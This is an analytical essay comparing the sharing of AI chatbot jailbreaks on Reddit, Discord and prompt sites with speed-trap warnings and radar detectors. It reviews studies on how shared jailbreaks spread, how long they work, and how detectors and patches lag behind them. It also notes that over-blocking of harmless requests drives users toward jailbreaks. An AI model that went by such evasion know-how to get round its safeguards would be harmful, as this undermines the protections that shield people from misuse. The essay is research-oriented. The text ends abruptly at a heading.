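# Sharing Ways Around AI Safeguards: Lessons from Speed Traps, Checkpoints and Inspections

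## How deterrence works and what changes when people share warnings

Drivers who meet a sobriety checkpoint sometimes post its location to a local group, and those who read the post take another road. Some users of AI chatbots likewise post prompts that get past the chatbots' safeguards, and readers copy them. In both cases, one person goes to the trouble of learning how a check works, and everyone in the group can use the result. A group or app that spreads this information is a warning network. Criminologists and economists have studied road enforcement for decades, so researchers on AI safeguards can borrow their theories and measurements. Not all of this work may carry over, because a checkpoint mostly threatens drivers with a penalty, while many AI safeguards stop the act itself.

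A safeguard is any measure against the misuse of an AI system, including training the model to refuse, filters, account checks and access rules. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets the system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks by an international group of experts, defines the term slightly more narrowly, including only prompts that aim at harmful content. A patch is a change to a safeguard that stops a known jailbreak.

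A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks or reroutes what it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters built at the AI company Anthropic. One reads the user's message. The other scores the model's reply word by word as the model produces it, and can cut the reply off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) introduced a later design in which the filter judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because filters that looked at replies in isolation had proved vulnerable. A false positive is a harmless request that a filter blocks or, by extension, a sober driver whom a checkpoint delays.

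Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues require it to succeed reliably on the vast majority of questions in a domain and to yield detailed, specific answers. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) add that it must be a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unguarded model would give. This condition matters for sharing because a method that needs an expert's judgement at every step might meet Sharma and colleagues' definition, but a stranger who reads about it on a forum could do little with it.

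### The deterrence condition

Deterrence means preventing an act by making people expect that someone will catch and punish them for it. The standard economic account comes from Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated offending as an ordinary choice: a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the offender's income from the offence, f the penalty in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the person's utility function, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk this comes to Y − pf. Write b for the net benefit of the offence and F for the penalty, read p loosely as the chance of being caught and penalised, and the condition for offending is

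b > pF.

In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, Steven Shavell (2003) compares a 20% chance of a $1,000 sanction with a 40% chance of a $500 sanction. Both have an expected value of $200, so they deter a risk-neutral person equally, but a risk-averse person finds the $1,000 gamble worse.

Suppose a driver values the offence at $120 and faces a 20% chance of a $1,000 penalty. The expected sanction is $200, so the driver obeys. If a warning network lets the driver avoid a share w of encounters with police, the chance of being caught falls from p to p(1 − w). When w is one half, the chance is 10% and the expected sanction is $100, which is less than the offence is worth, so the driver offends. The tipping point is w = 1 − b/(pF), which here is 0.4, so a network that reports fewer than four checks in ten would not change this driver's decision. To restore the expected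 sanction to $200, the authorities would have to multiply either the penalty or the number of checks by 1/(1 − w), assuming the network keeps reporting the same share of checks. That is a doubling when w is one half and a tenfold increase when w is 0.9.

The warning lowers p only for people who receive it. If a share m of drivers use the network, and they are otherwise like everyone else, the average chance of being caught is p(1 − mw). If one driver in ten uses a network that reveals half the checks, that average falls by only 5%. But users may differ from other drivers, because the people with the most to gain from a warning have the most reason to sign up. Researchers have surveyed drivers to find out whether they do differ.

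Raising a fine costs the state less than adding patrols, but the evidence suggests that it is a weaker deterrent than raising the chance of being caught. Becker noted that offenders seem to respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his model implies that they like risk, at least over the relevant range. For such people, doubling the fine does not make up for halving the chance of paying it. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reaches a similar view from later studies, concluding that the certainty of apprehension deters much more than the severity of the punishment. One of those studies looked for a sudden drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when young people start to face adult courts and much heavier sentences, and found almost none. However, much of this evidence concerns prison terms that were already long, and Nagin thinks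 that short sentences do deter at the margin, so the evidence does not show that traffic fines or account bans make no difference.

The effect is easier to see when the risk of being caught collapses. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery, which visible patrols deter, rose sharply, while fraud changed less.

### What people believe about being caught

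Criminologists distinguish general deterrence, the effect of the threat of punishment on people at large, from specific deterrence, the effect of actual punishment on the person who receives it. General deterrence depends on how likely people think punishment is. A driver who doesn't know how many patrols are out tonight has to guess p, and the police try to raise that guess. This is hard to do. *Speed Enforcement and Adjudication*, a review chapter from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, reports a survey of European studies which found that enforcement has to rise to more than three times its initial level before drivers' sense of the risk changes appreciably. The effect of a marked police car is also local. In one experiment on semi-rural roads, speeds dropped close to the limit beside the car, but the effect halved roughly every 900 metres beyond it. The effect lasted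 three days after a single episode of enforcement and up to six days after repeated episodes.

Warnings affect this in a way the formula leaves out. When police in one study varied the position of their patrols along commuter routes, the slowing effect seemed to reach further down the road. The National Academies point out that drivers might have caused this themselves by reporting patrols over CB radio or flashing their headlights. A driver who hears only that there is a patrol somewhere ahead may slow down for several kilometres, while one who sees its exact position on a map can slow down for just 200 metres. The finding was inconclusive, but it is a reason to ask how exact a warning is before assuming that it weakens enforcement.

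Stafford and Warr (1993), in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, offered a different account of where these beliefs come from. They argued that the public and the punished don't need separate theories, because everybody draws on both direct experience and what they know of other people's experience. Both kinds of experience include punishment avoidance, meaning offending without being punished. A person who drives home drunk and meets no police learns that offending can go unpunished, and so does a friend who hears about it. Stafford and Warr proposed this theory without testing it. They acknowledged that it makes testing harder, because a survey would have to ask people about their own and their peers' offences and escapes from punishment, as well as the risks they see for themselves and for others.

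Their scheme fits warning networks well. A network helps its members avoid encounters with police and also gives them a steady stream of other people's escapes, so it can lower both the actual p and the p that members perceive. It could also raise perceived p, if the feed is so full of checkpoints that members come to think police are everywhere.

### Blocking an act and deterring it

A filter does not depend on belief, because it stops a request equally well whether or not the sender has heard of it. But the person whose request it stops has usually lost only the minute it took to type. In the condition above, p may be close to 1, but F is close to zero, so pF is too. Nagin makes the general point that certainty deters only if it leads to something unpleasant. He is discussing a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of a short spell in jail strongly motivated people to pay their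 unpaid court fines. A filter that catches 99 attempts in 100 and does nothing else gives the person behind them no reason to refrain from the next one. That person also learns immediately which attempts failed, which is better feedback than drivers usually get from the police.

Real systems both block misuse and penalize it. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that blocks misuse by training its model to refuse and by filtering requests and replies. It penalizes misuse by suspending and then banning accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and by reporting the worst cases to the authorities. It also checks identities, because a ban is a weak penalty if the user can simply open another account.

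Clymer and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in time, including the time needed to replace banned accounts. The developer hires testers to attack the safeguards but does not actually ban them, since that would interrupt the search. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds hours to their clock, using an estimate from a separate team whose job is to get past the identity checks. In an invented example, an attempt takes a minute and one in 1,000 succeeds, so an attacker needs about 17 hours on average. If one blocked attempt in 50 also leads to a ban, and a new account takes five hours to obtain, the same search involves about 20 bans and another 100 hours, making it about seven times as long even though the filter is no better.

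The same paper gives a formula for how long safeguards delay a would-be attacker. Someone who needs r answers and can use Q of them per day takes r/Q days with an unguarded model and r/Q + E(r) days with a guarded one, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. E(r) grows with r if every question needs its own jailbreak, but a universal jailbreak has to be developed only once. For a person who copies one from a forum, E(r) is little more than the time it takes to find the post, so the safeguards add almost no delay.

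### Pooling the search

A check that stops 999 in 1,000 people acting alone can still fail against a large group that shares workarounds. Suppose 5,000 people each look for a workaround, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. The expected number of people with a workaround is five if nobody shares, but nearly 5,000 if the finders share with the whole group.

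Clymer and colleagues expect that many people who find and share jailbreaks will have no harmful purpose themselves, just as a driver who posts a checkpoint's location may be sober.

The result depends on assumptions that may overstate the risk or that a defender may be able to change. The most doubtful is that people search independently, since members of one community read the same posts and try the same tricks. If the 5,000 people amount to only 100 independent searches, because groups of 50 all try the same things, the chance of at least one success falls to about 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that everyone who finds a workaround publishes it. If only one in five does, the chance that the group gets a workaround is about 63%. That is one argument for paying people to report jailbreaks privately, as the imaginary developer does. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets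 when the price is low enough for a novice to afford.

The example also assumes that people can copy a jailbreak without effort, payment or risk. That assumption fails if the method takes skill, if the finder charges for it, or if every user who tries it puts an account at risk. The example also leaves out patching. Public sharing exposes a jailbreak to the developer as well as to other users, and in Clymer and colleagues' scenario the developer retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on whatever jailbreaks have turned up. The danger then depends on how many people can use the jailbreak before the developer patches it, and how much harm they can do in that time.

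Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available and the safeguards stop working. Risk rose and then levelled off. With their example settings, it took three months to cross the danger threshold, longer than the month they allow the developer to fix the safeguards or restrict access. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the margin is wide largely because they chose a kind of harm that takes a novice at least two weeks of work. A month would be far too slow for harm that needs only a few answers from the AI, and they leave that problem open.

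### Where the check is, how to pass it, and where there is none

Communities share three sorts of information about enforcement, which stay useful for different lengths of time. The first is the location of a check, which is what drivers usually warn each other about. It is useful until the police move, perhaps an hour later. It stays useful for longer when checks follow a regular timetable, because people learn on which days they need to comply. Economists have modelled this learning among fish sellers in Chile. Posts about which topics trigger a chatbot's filter are a rough equivalent.

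A method for passing a check is more useful than knowing the checkpoint's location, because the method still works if the checkpoint moves. Most shared jailbreaks are methods of this kind, and a single one can work for every user of a model until the developer patches it. The closest equivalent on the road is a radar detector, which picks up police radar on any highway.

People also tell one another where there is no check at all, such as a back road without patrols or an AI model that runs without filters. This can lead to displacement, where the offence moves to another place, time or tool and its total does not fall. Displacement does not always follow. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of police operations at crime hot spots, which found no material shift of crime to the surrounding streets and, in some cases, a fall there too. But those offenders had no live map of where the police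 were, and moving to an unfamiliar street has its own difficulties. A chatbot user who meets a refusal can open another service in a new browser tab, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without the developer's filters. The first developer can patch its own system but has no control over the one the user tries next.

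## Jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites

By the spring of 2023, a person who wanted to get past ChatGPT's safeguards could copy a jailbreak instead of writing one. Reddit had a forum for sharing them, r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Several groups on the messaging platform Discord had a channel for them, and the website JailbreakChat ranked them by votes. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the first year of this sharing, collecting 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The models they tested are long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but they also recorded who posted, how often, and where the prompts went next.

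The researchers collected prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord groups, three websites and two existing datasets. They mostly counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the poster had tagged it as one. Three people then read a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks. This agreement shows that the category is clear enough to apply, but not that every user's tag was right.

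### How a prompt spreads

One person experiments until a chatbot gives an answer it would normally refuse to give, then posts the prompt. Other users try it and report in the comments whether it worked, and many sites also let them vote on it. According to *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), prompts that people uploaded to JailbreakChat were briefly vetted before they appeared on the site. Logged-in users then voted them up or down, and could change their votes later. The prompts with the most net votes appeared at the top of the page. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also used votes when they gathered 448 jailbreaks from forums and websites for *Don't Listen To Me*. They filtered out those with negative votes because they took a low score to mean that a prompt worked badly.

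People who like a prompt often change it and post their own version. Shen and colleagues sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 groups. Each "community", as they call these groups, is a set of related texts, and the same person could contribute to several. About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared them over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

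Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and that the rest soon disappear. Their tests only partly support this. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, prompts from the 11 largest families got an answer to a forbidden question 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a random sample from the smaller families. The difference was larger among very strong prompts, with 27% of those tested from the large families succeeding more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% from the smaller ones. Even so, a developer who patches only the famous prompts leaves many effective ones in circulation.

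New prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts spread from Discord much more slowly, reaching the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. In the Discord comments, the researchers found members asking one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

From September 2023, websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks in the collection. The largest source was FlowGPT, a site where users publish prompts of all kinds. People had also begun to publish jailbreaks on such sites already paired with a model, so visitors no longer had to copy anything. But the shift to websites may partly reflect what FlowGPT's users meant by "jailbreak". Piet and colleagues re-examined 2,674 entries labeled as jailbreaks in the public version of this dataset. They removed 1,036, all from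 FlowGPT, because these were long role-play stories written to draw out explicit content and could not be reused for other requests. Only about 900 of the entries were universal jailbreaks.

### Who takes part and why

In Shen and colleagues' data, 632 of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak shared only one. Another 28 kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. If those prompts were all different, these 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, supplied about 18% of the collection. The user behind the busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks in three Discord groups over 250 days, and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

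Readers far outnumber contributors. In late 2023, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and the researchers extracted prompts from 183 accounts there, or 1.4%. This is an undercount because their software looked for prompts in a standard format, but contributors would still be a small minority if the true number were several times higher.

In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, some inexperienced people wrote working jailbreaks, including some of a kind the researchers had not seen before. The 92 participants, half of whom rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five out of ten or lower, each tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They worked alone and could make as many attempts as they liked. The self-rated experts succeeded more often and obtained more detailed answers, and some novices never succeeded. Access to ChatGPT as an assistant made no statistically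 significant difference. The task was mild and the model was weak by today's standards, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many amateurs could get past a current filter.

The study is more informative about how people search for jailbreaks. In the expert half, 41 participants imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, often down to the same keywords. The novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because the novices had read fewer examples. This suggests that veterans of the same forum do not search independently, so a steady supply of newcomers may help a jailbreaking community more than their skill alone would suggest.

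The best evidence on motives comes from ordinary chatbot users, few of whom are likely to belong to such a community. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter had tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused. Asked why, 129 said they wanted to explore its limits, 121 did it for entertainment, and 120 wanted specific information, with some giving more than one reason. The respondents came from a larger sample in which 36% were weekly users, so the figures imply that around 9% of UK adults had tried it. However, the definition is broad enough to include someone who rephrased a harmless question once.

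Two respondents added their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. People like these look for jailbreaks only because a safeguard wrongly blocked them. Over-blocking therefore weakens security as well as annoying users, because it adds people to the search for jailbreaks. The survey does not show how large this group is, since it had no question about what information the 120 people wanted.

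Explicit content is clearly another large motive, judging by the 1,036 role-play prompts from FlowGPT. Other motives are harder to count. Votes give authors a public score, and a few jailbreakers, such as the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, have become well known. Some people look for weaknesses as research or for the bounties that developers pay, and some criminals sell access to models whose safeguards they have bypassed. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes people on social media trying jailbreaks on accounts they suspect of being bots, to expose them. A forum post seldom reveals its author's motive, and the person who copies it may have a different one.

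### How long a shared prompt works

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and asked every question five times. An answer counted as a success if it addressed the question instead of refusing or evading it. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the list included questions about political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which the model often answered. The jailbreaks made a bigger difference to requests about illegal activity, where the success rate rose from 5% to 52% on average. Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had stayed online for more than 240 days.

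A prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working, so the researchers repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. A prompt that first appeared in January and matched these averages would have worked for at least five months and failed within ten. Five months is much longer than the 24-hour retraining cycle in Clymer and colleagues' imaginary company.

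The November patch also had an obvious weakness. The model was apparently reacting to the wording of the jailbreak and not to the request, because it still refused when the researchers attached the blocked prompts to harmless questions, such as a simple sum. Light rewording undid much of the improvement, raising the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as high as 86%. Some prompts from smaller families needed no rewording, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time.

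Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat to reconstruct the voting on 76 universal jailbreaks from February to December 2023. One prompt after another became popular and then was overtaken by the next. The votes show what users preferred, which is only a rough guide to what worked. A prompt's net vote total reflects past and present success, and it can stay high after a patch unless people return to vote it down. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023. If so, the later changes in popularity were mostly among prompts that were already public.

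Piet and colleagues then tested how well a filter works despite this turnover. They built a dated set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, trained a detector on the first month, and ran it on the next nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They compared this static detector with one that they retrained every week, using its own verdicts as labels. With both set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, the static detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels did no better, so the improvement required no human labelling after the first month.

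In a sample of ordinary chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 prompts, or about one in 365. At that rate, a million requests would include about 2,700 jailbreaks. The static detector would miss about 115 of them and the retrained one about eight, and each would block about 1,000 harmless requests. If only one request in 100,000 were a jailbreak, either detector would still block about 1,000 harmless requests in a million to catch ten jailbreaks.

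The comparison probably overstates the benefit of retraining. The researchers simulated most of the jailbreaks in the set by drawing ten prompts a day from the JailbreakChat list, favouring those with many votes or a fast-rising score. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it, which a warning network would help them do. Retraining on the detector's own verdicts also works only if it starts with enough human labels. With one week of labels instead of a month, and monthly retraining, the retrained detector did about as well as the static one.

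The retrained detector did worse against entirely new kinds of attack, catching only 9% and 12% of attempts from two types of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from its training data. For such attacks, the researchers had a second tool, which separates a suspicious prompt from the request that came with it, attaches ten other harmful requests to the prompt, and checks whether a model answers them. It caught 40% and 59% of the new attacks. The tool would miss a jailbreak that works for only one question, but few other people would have a use for such a jailbreak.

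### Is there an arms race?

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied more than two million real conversations and found no evidence that jailbreaks become steadily more elaborate as developers patch and communities respond. They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, including length, range of vocabulary and how predictable the text was, and nearly all the differences were negligible. In WildChat, the only collection that let them follow changes over a long period, users' messages stayed about as complex and as toxic as before, while the chatbot's replies became less toxic from June 2023. They conclude that human ingenuity limits what ordinary users come up with, and that defenders can therefore catch up.

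Their definition of a jailbreak is the weak point. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's text and the chatbot's reply as toxic. This would include an exchange of insults but miss a polite, carefully disguised request for dangerous instructions. Their data on specialised users came from events at the hacker conference DEF CON and from ShareGPT, a site for sharing conversations, not from the Reddit and Discord groups where people trade prompts.

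Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version. The June update may well have made the chatbot's everyday replies less toxic without doing much to stop jailbreaks copied from forums.

In Shen and colleagues' data, shared jailbreaks got longer during 2023. They averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and their length peaked in the months when OpenAI released new versions. The extra length may not have helped, because longer prompts were not significantly more successful.

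On balance, I think the evidence supports continuing adaptation but not a steady climb in sophistication.

Piet and colleagues' static detector got worse over nine months because the wording of jailbreaks changed, and new wording can be just as simple as the old. The average user is also a poor guide to the danger, because one skilled person can share jailbreaks with everyone else. Creo and colleagues themselves worry that researchers will publish jailbreaks more sophisticated than anything users would invent, and that laypeople will copy them. Automation could have a similar effect. Yu and colleagues gave 766 failed prompts from their experiment to an AI system that revised them repeatedly, and it turned 729 into working jailbreaks against the models of the time.

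Prompts in a more recent collection succeeded much less often. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 distinct prompts from public English-language forums between January and May 2025. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the rewritten versions on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Harmful content appeared in 2.0% of the runs.

The 2% is a share of test runs, not of prompts, so the drop from 69% in 2023 doesn't show that jailbreaks had almost stopped working. The figure could be 2% because four of the 198 prompts worked in every version on every model, or because every prompt worked in one or two of its 71 versions. In the second case, an attacker willing to try every version could have used any of the prompts. The rewriting may also have spoiled some prompts that worked as posted. Another 45% of runs ended in partial or ambiguous answers.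 Elsewhere in the paper, success rates for prompts grouped by a risk score are 11% and 17%, which are hard to reconcile with 2% overall.

The differences between platforms warrant the same caution. Prompts from Discord succeeded in 2.8% of runs, those from Reddit in 2.1%, those from security forums in 1.7% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub in 1.3%. Gasmi and colleagues attribute Discord's higher rate to its live conversation, which lets members refine an attack together quickly. They did not test that explanation, and the differences are small by their own measure of effect size. Success rates varied more between models, from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

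Their results on transfer between models may be more useful. Only 17% of the rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time across several families of models. In 2023, by contrast, the best prompts written for ChatGPT worked more than 90% of the time on four other companies' models. If jailbreaks now carry over less easily, a community has to do more work for each model it wants to use. However, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a simple prompt that had produced such images in ChatGPT also worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. That prompt came from professional testers, so it shows that simple, portable jailbreaks still existed in July 2026, but not how widely people shared them.

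### Reddit's ban and the move to other platforms

In December 2025 Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The forum had more than 229,000 members by then, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, reported that Reddit gave members no warning and posted a notice citing its Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. Reddit did not explain in the notice how the forum had broken the rule.

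At about the same time, X changed its terms of service to prohibit jailbreaking and other attempts to override safety controls through prompts. From 15 January 2026, users who broke this rule could lose their accounts. Reddit's ban makes jailbreaks harder to find, whereas X's rule raises the penalty for using them, which is F in the deterrence condition. How much this deters users depends on how often X enforces the rule and how much they would mind losing their accounts.

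PiunikaWeb also reported that displaced Reddit users were filling Discord servers, that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, and that GitHub was removing repositories. It gave no numbers, so it is unclear whether most of the 229,000 members moved or lost interest. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* also points to a report by the news site 404 Media about a group on the messaging app Telegram.

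Closing a public forum may keep jailbreak prompts from casual users, since someone who would have copied the top post may never find the Discord group or bother to join. But prompts shared in the group may last longer if the developer takes longer to notice them. Suppose 1,000 people a day use a prompt from a public forum and the developer patches it after five days, for a total of 5,000 uses. If the same prompt reaches only 50 people a day in a private group but goes unpatched for 120 days, it is used 6,000 times, slightly more than if the forum had stayed open. If the developer patches it after 60 days, the total is only 3,000.

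The developer of a hosted chatbot has an advantage over traffic police because every use of a jailbreak on the chatbot passes through its computers. It can find a popular prompt in its logs without reading any forum. Sharing a prompt in a private group hides it from the developer only while too few people use it to stand out, or if they use it on a model that runs elsewhere. The developer cannot see use elsewhere, whether or not Reddit allows the forum.

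The people who leave after a ban may also differ from those who stay. People who want forbidden answers have a stronger reason to follow the prompts to Discord than people who came for entertainment, who can easily find another pastime. A smaller community could then contain a larger proportion of people with harmful aims, even if there were fewer of them, and membership counts before and after the ban would not show this.

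### How many users cause harm

None of these studies tracked people who copied a jailbreak to see what they did with the answer. Shen and colleagues counted posts and measured whether models answered, but an answer can still be wrong or useless. Yu and colleagues watched volunteers carry out an assigned task for a $15 gift card. Grosse and Ebert asked people why they had pushed past a refusal, not what they did afterwards, and point out that risky behaviour does not translate directly into actual risk.

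The studies are compatible with one in 1,000 of r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members having intended serious harm, which would be 229 people, or one in 100,000, which would be about two. Even a correct count of intentions would not measure the harm caused by sharing jailbreaks, because some of those people would fail and others could have found the same information without a chatbot.

Developers are best placed to narrow the range. They could search their logs for known shared prompts, count the accounts that used them, and sort the attached requests by subject and severity. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test their detectors on providers' own traffic, but privacy restrictions ruled that out, so they simulated it from votes. With logs, developers could distinguish users who wanted a gory scene from those who wanted working malware, but to learn whether the second group ever used the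 malware, someone would have to connect the logs to police reports or security incidents. Users who had moved to a model on their own computers would not appear in the logs.

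## Radar detectors and the speed enforcement built to defeat them

Researchers who study jailbreaks can rarely see what people do after copying one. Speeding is easier to study, because anyone with a speed gun can measure how fast people drive before, during and after a warning. American researchers did this in the 1980s, when many drivers had bought radar detectors, which sound an alarm when police radar is nearby. Police and road authorities have tried several ways to counter the detectors, from banning them to timing vehicles over several miles.

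### How a detector gives warning

Police radar sends out a radio wave and picks up the echo from a moving vehicle. The echo's frequency differs from that of the original wave in proportion to the vehicle's speed. In the K band, one of two frequency bands that US police radar used in the 1980s, the difference is about 72 hertz for each mile per hour. A detector is a radio receiver tuned to the same bands, and it alerts a speeding driver early enough to slow down and avoid a ticket (Pezoldt and Brackett, 1987, *The Influence of Radar Detectors on Texas Highway Traffic Speeds*).

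A radar detector can warn a driver early because the beam only has to reach the car, while the police radar relies on an echo that has to travel back. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the beam's strength at the detector to a quarter and the echo's strength at the radar to a sixteenth. A detector can therefore pick up the beam from well beyond the range at which the radar can measure the car's speed. If the radar transmits constantly, an approaching driver's detector will also respond while the officer is measuring another car.

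Early police radar transmitted constantly and at high power. According to The Truth About Cars' *The Insider's Guide to Speed Enforcement Pt. 2* (2008), a simple receiver called the Fuzzbuster could pick it up. The Fuzzbuster appeared after the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974 and the federal government paid for large numbers of radar guns. In Pezoldt and Brackett's tests, even a small battery-powered transmitter set off detectors up to about half a mile away. A driver doing 70 mph takes 26 seconds to cover that distance and so has plenty of time to brake.

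### How long drivers slow down

In one roadside study that exposed passing traffic to police radar, the share of vehicles travelling more than 10 mph over the limit fell from 42% to 28%, but a mile later it had risen to 38%. About 45% of the speeding vehicles had detectors. The vehicles with detectors slowed by about 15% and regained nearly half of the lost speed within the mile, so a driver who had been doing 75 mph would have slowed to about 64 and sped up again to about 69.

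The traffic as a whole reacted much as it does to a marked police car. According to the National Academies, the effect of a marked car halves roughly every 900 metres, which would leave 29% of it after a mile. Here 4 of the 14 percentage points remained, also 29%. The exact match is probably luck, but the similarity suggests that a detector in effect makes a hidden radar visible.

Pezoldt and Brackett compared traffic speeds with and without a detectable radar signal on more than 1,000 miles of Texas highway, all with a 55 mph limit. They retuned police radar to a frequency that detectors could not receive, and used it to measure the speed of oncoming vehicles from two unmarked cars about five miles apart. The second car also carried an ordinary radar that transmitted continuously. Most vehicles met both cars within minutes, so any difference in speed was probably a response to the ordinary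 radar. The share of trucks exceeding 65 mph fell from 16.5% without detectable radar to 5.5% with it. The average speed of cars did not change, but the share of cars above 70 mph fell from 4.3% to 2.8%.

Some of the drivers who slowed down may not have owned a detector. They could have heard a warning over CB radio from someone who had one, or braked because the vehicle in front did.

The same researchers then repeated the measurements in four states for the federal road safety agency, observing more than 30,000 vehicles (Pezoldt and Brackett, 1988, *The Impact of Radar Detectors on Highway Traffic Safety*). The table gives the share of vehicles traveling more than 5 mph over the limit on each state's fastest interstates.

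| State | Trucks, no detectable radar | Trucks, detectable radar | Cars, no detectable radar | Cars, detectable radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 27.1% | 16.2% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| New York | 40.0% | 26.9% | 78.8% | 63.4% |
| Texas | 22.9% | 4.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| New Mexico | 10.9% | 2.3% | 15.8% | 9.7% |

Truck drivers reacted to the radar signal more than car drivers did, which fits the researchers' view that truckers were more likely to carry detectors and CB radios. On some types of road, though, the signal made no measurable difference, and in Ohio slightly more cars exceeded 65 mph with the detectable radar on than with it off.

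### Do detectors make people drive faster?

These measurements show that people with detectors slow down near radar, but not how fast they would drive where there are no police if they had no detector. Police organisations argued that detectors encourage speeding everywhere. Manufacturers replied that nobody had demonstrated this, and the Texas researchers agreed that their data could also be explained by people who like to drive fast buying detectors, since they would speed anyway.

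The deterrence condition from earlier, b > pF, shows how both sides could be right about different drivers. Suppose that one stretch of road in 20 has radar, that the fine is $200, and that police fine every speeder they measure. Without a detector, a driver expects to lose $10 by speeding on a stretch. A driver who values speeding at $5 a stretch obeys the limit everywhere without a detector, but only on one stretch in 20 with it. A driver who values it at $20 speeds everywhere without a detector, and slows down on one stretch in 20 with it. The detector makes the first driver speed much more and the second slightly less, so its overall effect depends on which kind of driver buys one.

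Crash records have not settled the matter. In a 1987 telephone survey by the polling firm Yankelovich, detector users reported driving an average of 233,933 miles between accidents, about a third more than non-users' 174,554. Lund, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, objected that the two groups differed in age, sex, social background and annual mileage, and that the survey did not report which types of road they used. Motorways are safer per mile than town roads, so people who drive long distances on motorways tend to have fewer accidents per mile with or without a detector. Lund also noted that the comparison could not show whether the users would have crashed less without their detectors.

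Supporters also argued that detectors extend the reach of the police by alerting more drivers to each patrol. Pezoldt and Brackett answered that a detector also tells drivers when there is no radar, which is the case on most roads most of the time. They personally judged detectors to be a negative influence because they weaken the impression that police might be anywhere. But they advised the agency not to fund more research, because they considered a proper experiment expensive and ethically troubling. It would involve giving detectors to a random half of a group of drivers and waiting to see who crashed. The evidence supports the claim that detectors help people avoid tickets, but does not establish whether they raise speeds or crashes overall.

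### Banning the device

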